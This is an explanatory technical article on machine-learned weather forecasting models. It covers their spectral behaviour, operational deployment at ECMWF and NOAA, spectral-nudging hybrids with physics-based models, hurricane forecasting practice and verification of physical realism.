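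NeuralGCM's shortage of energy is partly due to the limit of its own grid. On the study's 1-degree grid, the spectra extend to wavenumber 179, a wavelength of about 220 km. NeuralGCM's grid reaches only about wavenumber 130, so it had to fall short beyond that point. For the other models, the 1-degree grid leaves out wavelengths from 220 km down to the limit of their own grids, where noise would be strongest.

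The growth of energy in GenCast and AIFS-ENS is harder to dismiss, though their data could account for some of it. AIFS-ENS was trained last on operational analyses, which contain more fine detail than ERA5, so it may add detail when it starts from ERA5. Chen and colleagues took their GenCast forecasts from Google DeepMind's WeatherNext archive, which *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes as operational forecasts, distinct from the original tests on ERA5. But operational analyses and ERA5 differ mainly at wavelengths below about 200 km, and the growth was already visible at longer wavelengths.

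*A spectral test of the butterfly effect and physical consistency* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) supports the finding for GenCast. It compared GenCast's forecasts throughout 2021 with those of the IFS and found that GenCast's spectrum had a persistent flat tail where the energy should keep falling. According to *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, an article about the study, GenCast's maps of how sharply the wind changes from place to place look grainy, like television static, and lack the thin, sharp filaments that mark the edges of the jet stream. Maps of this kind exaggerate noise, but the missing filaments are a real loss of structure.

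Price and colleagues found that GenCast's spectra closely match ERA5's, but this does not necessarily conflict with the build-up described above. Subich and colleagues point out that spectra span so many powers of ten that large differences look small on the usual logarithmic plots. The variable matters too. Bonev and colleagues saw the build-up in 500 hPa height, as did Lang and colleagues. That field is naturally very smooth, so a little noise soon exceeds the true signal at short wavelengths.

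The year-round and single-date studies disagree about how GenCast's members diverge at the largest scales. Kim and colleagues found that the differences between members grew too slowly there, while Chen and colleagues found growth much like that in the IFS. The year-round study is the better guide. At wavenumber 100, Chen and colleagues found that GenCast, AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3 members already differed about as much at the first step as the IFS members did. The three learned models' internal noise creates these differences immediately, so the experiment does not test whether the models could amplify a tiny disturbance. GenCast could not do so realistically when Selz and Craig gave every member the same noise. NeuralGCM's members differed less than a tenth as much at this scale, and the differences did not grow. The spectrum of these differences was also nearly flat above wavenumber 100,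 which suggests that the noise fed in at the start had produced random differences instead of weather-like ones.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the build-up in GenCast and AIFS-ENS comes from the models' noise, which is independent from point to point. This is plausible because such noise has equal energy in every wave pattern, and there are 2k + 1 patterns at wavenumber k. The energy of the noise therefore rises roughly in proportion to k, while the energy of the wind falls as k⁻³. Noise with 0.01 per cent of the wind's energy at wavenumber 20 would have about 40 per cent of it at wavenumber 160. If a network failed to remove all of its noise, the remainder would show first at the shortest wavelengths.

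But GenCast and AIFS-ENS, unlike FourCastNet 3, also step forward by adding a change to the previous map. Bonev and colleagues tried that method and found it less stable in long forecasts, because it carries small errors from each step into the next. In AIFS-ENS, smoothing the previous map removed most of the build-up even though the noise was still independent from point to point, so the noise cannot be the whole cause. Retraining AIFS-ENS with smooth noise and no other change would show how much of the remaining build-up comes from the noise.

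## How forecasting centres use the models

On 12 May 2026 ECMWF ended its daily runs of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FourCastNet. It had run such outside models experimentally since 2023 and published the charts. Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) explain in *Farewell to the external AI models* that the models had become dated. Pangu-Weather forecasts no rain, and the developers of GraphCast and FourCastNet had moved on to ensemble models. Weather services now run their own learned models, several of them descended from GraphCast, alongside physics-based models. The learned models still need the physics-based ones for starting data.

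### The learned models in operation

ECMWF runs AIFS as a single forecast, AIFS Single, and as an ensemble, AIFS ENS. Version 2 of both went live on the day the outside models stopped, together with Cycle 50r1, a major upgrade of the IFS. ECMWF says it aims to combine the two kinds of model, not replace the physics-based one (*Newsletter No. 187*, 2026). However, it no longer issues the physics-based HRES forecast separately, because HRES duplicated the control member of the IFS ensemble (ECMWF, 2026).

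The US National Weather Service, part of NOAA, introduced three forecasting systems in December 2025. AIGFS is GraphCast trained further on US analyses, and AIGEFS is an ensemble built from the same network. HGEFS combines the members of AIGEFS with those of GEFS, the physics-based ensemble. A 16-day AIGFS forecast uses 0.3 per cent of the computing that the physics-based GFS needs, according to NOAA (2025). The GFS is still in use, and the service proposed a new version of it in April 2026.

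| | Forecasts | In operation since | Physics-based counterpart | A weakness the centre names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS Single | 1 | February 2025 | IFS | Smooth below about 1,000 km; cyclone winds too weak |
| AIFS ENS | 50, plus a control | Mid-2025 | IFS ensemble | False patterns over high ground after day 10 |
| AIGFS | 1 | December 2025 | GFS | Poor cyclone intensity in version 1.0 |
| AIGEFS | 31 | December 2025 | GEFS | Range of outcomes needs improvement |
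| HGEFS | 62 | December 2025 | Includes GEFS | Hurricane intensity needs improvement |

Germany and Canada also run learned models in real time, called AICON and GEML.

NOAA reports that HGEFS outperforms both of its component ensembles on most measures. Pooling two ensembles can reduce error even when they are equally accurate. If two ensemble means each have a squared error of V, and their errors have a correlation of r, the squared error of their average is V(1 + r)/2. With r = 0.8, the error falls by 10 per cent. The gain depends on the two models making different mistakes, which is a practical reason to keep both, but pooling does not make any individual member more realistic.

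NOAA has changed AIGFS to address its weak storms. The National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) describes a new training loss for the version in operation since 27 July. The loss compares waves on the sphere instead of grid points, much as the Canadian team's did for GraphCast. Uncertainty about wind direction made GraphCast's winds too slow on average. The new loss scores wind speed and direction instead of the eastward and northward components, so lowering the speed no longer reduces the penalty when the direction is uncertain.

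The service reports stronger cyclones, better rain forecasts and less blurring, but its notice gives no figures. In its *Change Log*, NOAA describes the improved hurricane intensity as comparable to the GFS's. NOAA attributes the new loss to version 1.0 there, but its launch statement reported worse intensity for that version, so the comparison probably applies to the upgrade. Matching the GFS is a modest standard for hurricanes, because forecasters have specialised regional models for them.

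The learned models also produce less than a weather service needs. ECMWF's *Implementation of AIFS ENS v2* (2026) lists forecasts every six hours on 14 pressure levels, while the IFS computes 137 levels every seven and a half minutes. It lists no wind gusts or CAPE, a measure of thunderstorm energy. AIFS ENS v2 adds snow cover, but ECMWF's *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* confirms that snow depth, which ECMWF had planned to add, is still missing. The model that NOAA contributed to WP-MIP has 13 levels, compared with 127 in the GFS. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues conclude that learned models that supply only some of the required fields cannot directly replace physics-based ones.

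ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* lists defects besides smoothness and weak winds. The model too rarely forecasts cloud cover of 0 or 100 per cent, and has sometimes forecast rain without any cloud. It also repeatedly forecasts rain of less than about 0.1 mm in six hours over the Sahara. In a test from February 2025, convective showers made up 47 per cent of its global rain, compared with 56 per cent in the IFS, though ECMWF does not know which figure is more accurate.

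The ensemble has fewer problems with fine detail, but according to ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues*, its cloud fields look closer to a 1-degree grid than a 0.25-degree one. The spread among its members is also too large relative to their average error, for example in 850 hPa temperature between days 2 and 8.

Some of these entries date from version 1. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the new AIFS Single is somewhat less smooth. The new ensemble has limits that reduce false drizzle. It also uses a loss that scores several scales at once, instead of smoothing the previous map to stay stable as version 1 did.

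### Dependence on the physics-based analysis

Every AIFS forecast starts from the IFS analysis, which combines observations with a short IFS forecast. A change to the IFS therefore changes the data the learned model receives, even if the model itself stays the same. ECMWF trained AIFS ENS v2 without using observations directly.

Ben Bouallègue and colleagues measured the effect before the May upgrade. They started each model from two months of analyses made with Cycle 50r1, checked the forecasts against those analyses, and compared the errors with those from the older cycle. IFS forecasts improved. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet were about as accurate as before, while GraphCast, Aurora and AIFS 1.1 got worse. The last stage of training for those three models used recent IFS analyses, which normally improves a model but also makes it depend on the details of those analyses. GraphCast became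 too cold over north-eastern Europe and Russia, possibly because the new cycle treats sea ice differently.

In AIFS version 1, errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20 per cent. Clare and colleagues report that adding several months of experimental Cycle 50r1 analyses from 2024 to the training data for version 2 restored accuracy, except for a small loss in the Arctic, where the sample contained little winter sea ice. Physics-based products also need updating. With each new IFS cycle, ECMWF recalibrates ecPoint, a statistical method that converts IFS rain into forecasts for individual places (ECMWF, 2026). But the IFS itself benefited from its better starting data immediately, while the learned models had to be retrained first.

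In 2025, after an earlier IFS upgrade had changed the soil moisture in the starting data, AIFS Single began to produce spots of rain far from any weather system. ECMWF (2026) calls them "rain pox" in its slides. The spots recurred at the same grid points, including one in the Fens of eastern England and one in southern Mongolia, even under high pressure and clear skies. Most amounted to 1 or 2 mm a day, but some reached 25 mm.

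The network had learned a false link between soil moisture and rain. Wet soil and rain occur together in the training data because rain wets the soil, and a network can minimise error without learning which causes which. ECMWF cut the weight of soil moisture in the loss by a factor of 100 and retrained the model, and the spots of false rain disappeared. By the usual scores, the new version had equivalent skill to the old one.

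### Spectral nudging

A centre can use a learned forecast without accepting its small scales. In spectral nudging, a physics-based model runs as usual while a correction pulls its largest waves towards the learned forecast. In 2025, Husain and colleagues at Canada's weather service used this method to nudge their model, GEM, towards GraphCast's forecasts. They nudged temperature and wind between 850 and 250 hPa, and only at wavelengths above roughly 2,000 km. At large scales, the nudged forecasts were as accurate as ordinary GEM forecasts with lead times up to 34 hours shorter.

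ECMWF's version, which *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* describes, works as follows.

1. A special version of AIFS makes a ten-day forecast from the same analysis as the IFS and saves the result every six hours. It has all 137 IFS levels, which avoids conversion between levels, but a grid of only about 120 km, since the nudging uses no fine detail.
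2. Software converts the forecast into vorticity and virtual temperature (temperature with a small correction for moisture), splits both into waves, and keeps wavenumbers 0 to 20, or wavelengths above about 2,000 km.
3. At every time step, the IFS compares its own large waves with those from AIFS and moves them slightly closer:

∂X/∂t = physics − (f g / τ) (X_IFS − X_AIFS).

Here X is the vorticity or virtual temperature, and τ is the relaxation time, 12 hours. The factor g fades to zero above the tropopause, the top of the weather layer, where AIFS is less reliable. The factor f starts at about 0.12 because the IFS does better alone at the start of a forecast. It reaches one half after 2.4 hours and is close to 1 by 12 hours.

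At full strength, the nudging removes only about 1 per cent of the difference between the IFS and AIFS in each time step of seven and a half minutes. If the IFS drifted away from AIFS by 1 degree a day, the two would settle half a degree apart, or a quarter of a degree with a relaxation time of six hours. The nudging is weak enough that the IFS still develops its own weather, and its equations produce fronts, rain and local winds consistent with the corrected large-scale flow.

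The correction leaves out divergence because six-hourly output cannot capture the atmospheric tide, which rises and falls twice a day. Two samples per cycle are too few to reconstruct it. When ECMWF also nudged the divergence, the distorted tide made forecasts of tropical pressure worse.

WP-MIP includes three such hybrids:

| | Learned guide | Cutoff wavelength | Relaxation time |
|---|---|---|---|
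| Canada | Canada's version of GraphCast | 2,500 km | 12 hours |
| ECMWF | AIFS on IFS levels | 2,000 km | 12 hours |
| UK Met Office | An earlier version of AIFS | 2,000 km | 6 hours |

McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues found that the hybrids' wind spectra at day ten generally follow those of the physics-based models, with far more mesoscale energy than the learned guides have. The root-mean-square error in 500 hPa temperature was 0.1 to 0.2 degrees higher than the guide's. They attribute the difference to the double penalty on the extra detail, so most of it probably doesn't reflect a loss of large-scale skill. Nudging also transfers the guide's errors, and the Canadian hybrid inherited its guide's drift towards cold temperatures.

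The hybrids have too little energy near the cutoff. The learned guides begin to lose energy at about the same wavelength, so nudging towards them weakens the hybrids' waves. Training on the usual 72-hour forecasts had damped even waves longer than 2,000 km, so ECMWF reduced the problem by training its special AIFS on 36-hour forecasts instead. A guide with a realistic spectrum works better. In *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues, 2026), each of 50 IFS members is nudged towards its own member of a version of AIFS ENS, and the hybrid's waves are only 1 to 2 per cent weaker than the IFS ensemble's. Pairing the members also keeps the ensemble from collapsing towards a single forecast.

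In daily forecasts over 21 months, the single-forecast hybrid gained up to a day and a half of skill over the IFS in the tropics and 12 to 18 hours elsewhere. It also had fewer very bad forecasts, or busts, which ECMWF defines as those with an anomaly correlation below 0.4 for 500 hPa height six days ahead. The hybrid had 17 busts over Europe, North America and East Asia, compared with 32 for the IFS. These numbers are small, but the reduction appeared in all three regions.

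The ensemble hybrid predicted tropical cyclone tracks better than the IFS ensemble, with similar intensity. Peak winds were about 5 to 8 metres per second too weak in both, compared with 12 to 15 in AIFS ENS, but AIFS ENS had the smallest track errors of the three. AIFS Single also kept about a day's lead over the single-forecast hybrid in the tropics, so part of the learned models' skill there seems to lie at scales below the cutoff. However, in tests on a coarser grid, nudging the ensemble down to about 1,000 km improved most upper-air scores by only 1 to 2 per cent, and going to about 500 km brought no further improvement.

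A hybrid gives up the learned models' greatest practical advantage, their low computing requirement, because it still needs the full physics-based run, plus 9 to 13 per cent more computing at ECMWF. Nudging could also hide faults in the physics-based model from its developers. ECMWF tested this by doubling the rate at which the model's simulated thunderclouds mix with the surrounding air, a change known to worsen tropical forecasts. With nudging, the change worsened forecasts of temperature and wind aloft by about half as much, but the effect was still clear, so developers would need to test changes without nudging too. Both ECMWF papers describe experiments, not an operational product. A centre that adopted the method could switch the nudging off and return to its ordinary forecast, a safeguard that a purely learned system does not have.

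### Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center

Forecasters make a similar division by hand when they take the large-scale pattern from learned models and use other sources for local wind and rain. ECMWF supports this in its guidance, which says that AIFS cannot and should not represent peaks narrower than its 28 km cells, such as the strongest winds near a cyclone. Smoothing also affects the tools forecasters use to read maps, such as software that draws fronts. This software marks temperature gradients above a threshold, so it detects less of a front as an AIFS forecast lengthens, whether or not the weather is becoming quieter.

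The National Hurricane Center (NHC) has used learned models since late June 2025. These come from Google DeepMind, ECMWF and the US weather service, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA. In 2026 the centre added the Google DeepMind model to some of its consensus aids, which blend several models' forecasts of track or intensity. Dan Brown, who heads the centre's operations, finds the learned models good at detecting shifts in complicated steering winds.

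The NHC judges each forecast product on its record. For Hurricane Isaias, Google DeepMind's model had the best track forecast, but NHC director Michael Brennan told Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that it did less well on intensity than the centre's blended forecast. The model, which has separate cyclone outputs, still contributes to some of the centre's intensity aids.

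The model can also generate 1,000 forecasts of the same storm. An outcome with a 1 per cent chance would appear in about ten of them, but would usually be missing from a 50-member ensemble. The larger ensemble helps capture rare tracks, but it helps with rare intensities only if the network can produce storms that strong.

NHC updates its forecasts every six hours, and an individual model's forecast can change sharply from one run to the next. Brennan considers continuity one of the main things the forecaster adds, because people cannot act on a warning that keeps changing. Forecasters also compare the models with aircraft and satellite observations of the storm's present structure, then work out the hazards on the ground. They find it harder to assess why a learned model produced its forecast. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that he is a little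 uncomfortable with right answers that nobody can explain. A forecaster who doubts a physics-based run can look for the trough or dry air responsible, but a learned model's forecast may show the same feature without that feature having determined the storm's predicted track.

### How much realism a forecast needs

One view is that a forecast should be judged by its accuracy for the people who use it. NHC adopted the Google DeepMind model on that basis. ECMWF's list of known issues gives another example. ECMWF trains AIFS on near-surface temperatures from a separate analysis that uses thermometer readings, so they are sometimes inconsistent with the air above. In such cases AIFS forecasts are often much more accurate than those of the IFS, whose temperatures are consistent with the air above. Someone deciding whether to protect a crop from frost therefore has no reason to prefer the more consistent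 IFS forecast.

The opposing view is that a forecast must be a physically possible state of the atmosphere, especially when people or other models combine several of its fields. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues link the development of hybrids to such concerns, citing *The primacy of physical simulation in the age of AI* by Smith and Thorpe (2026).

The false rain in AIFS could cause a large error in a flood model while barely changing the global error score. A fall of 25 mm over a cell 28 km wide is about 20 million cubic metres of water. If it all ran off within a day, it would add about 230 cubic metres per second to a river, more than three times the average flow of the Thames at London. But the globe has about 650,000 cells of that size, so if the global root-mean-square error of a day's rain were 5 mm, false rain of 25 mm in one cell would raise it by only about 0.0001 mm.

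The best forecast for solar power depends on the user. Suppose a layer of low cloud will either cover a solar farm all day or clear completely, with equal odds. A forecast of half cover has the smallest squared error on average. AIFS generally forecasts sunlight with smaller errors than the IFS. A trader who sells the farm's output every day may want the half-cover forecast, but it would mislead a grid operator who needs backup power for the overcast case, because half cover will not happen. An ensemble whose members are each either clear or overcast would serve both users.

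The case for requiring consistency is harder to make for waves. In a fully developed sea, wave height rises roughly with the square of the wind speed, so a wave model driven by winds 20 per cent too weak would make the waves about 36 per cent too low. AIFS version 2 forecasts waves directly instead of running a wave model on its winds. Clare and colleagues report that its errors in wave height, measured against satellites, are about 10 per cent smaller than those of the IFS. But this is an average over ordinary seas, and harbour masters are concerned with the highest waves under the strongest winds, where AIFS has a known bias.

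Some outputs, such as negative rainfall, are wrong for every user. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues give this example, citing *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026). Unless a network's output is constrained, small errors in dry places can push rainfall below zero. ECMWF now uses bounding layers to prevent negative rainfall and keep cloud cover between 0 and 100 per cent. An earlier version of the same paper, *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), reports that the bounds substantially improved rain forecasts, so in this case making the output more realistic also made it more accurate. But each bound limits a single variable, and a map with 10 mm of rain under a clear sky would satisfy both.

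Realism sometimes improves without affecting the scores. Version 2 of AIFS Single has a much better Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. In version 1, the vertical winds were too strong near the top of the atmosphere. Clare and colleagues found that the correction did not translate directly into better scores. It may therefore matter little to someone who needs only next week's temperature, but it matters to someone who calculates rain or the transport of smoke from the vertical wind. That user could not have detected the fault in version 1 from its scores.

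The two sides disagree partly because they have different products in mind. A forecast of a single variable at a single place can reasonably be judged on accuracy alone, provided that the measure reflects the user's losses and does not reward blurring. Fields that feed a flood model or a storm warning need to be jointly accurate. Physics-based models do not necessarily meet that requirement either, as the drifts in water and energy in HRES showed.

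### Verification beyond average error

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) is trying to develop practical tests of physical realism. It intends to use WP-MIP's archive, which held 42 sets of forecasts by July 2026, to support guidance for weather services that plan to adopt learned or hybrid models. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues consider competitive average scores necessary but not sufficient. They also use what they call falsification, in which they look for evidence that a forecast could not be a real state of the atmosphere. The simplest test checks for negative rain, and subtler ones check energy budgets and the consistency of physical processes. The project applies the tests to all classes of model, including physics-based ones, whose realism forecasters have tended to take for granted.

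The plan also includes blind trials, in which operational meteorologists judge rain forecasts without knowing which model made them. These could show whether the missing detail matters to a trained user, which can't be determined from a spectrum. Other groups will study extremes, tropical cyclones and particular regions. The regional work matters to countries without supercomputers, because a learned model may be the only global model they can run themselves. The United Nations wants every country to have early warnings by the end of 2027, but a service that relies on one model can't offset that model's faults by blending its forecasts with others.

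Individual centres are also publishing more of their own results. The National Weather Service's *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (2026) announced public web pages for its learned and pooled models in June. Such pages can cover each upgrade as it happens, whereas WP-MIP tests every model on the weather of 2024. The training data for ECMWF's current ensemble, AIFS ENS v2, already run to the end of that year, so WP-MIP could not test it fairly. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues expect the same overlap in other updated models and have not yet decided what should replace the fixed test year.
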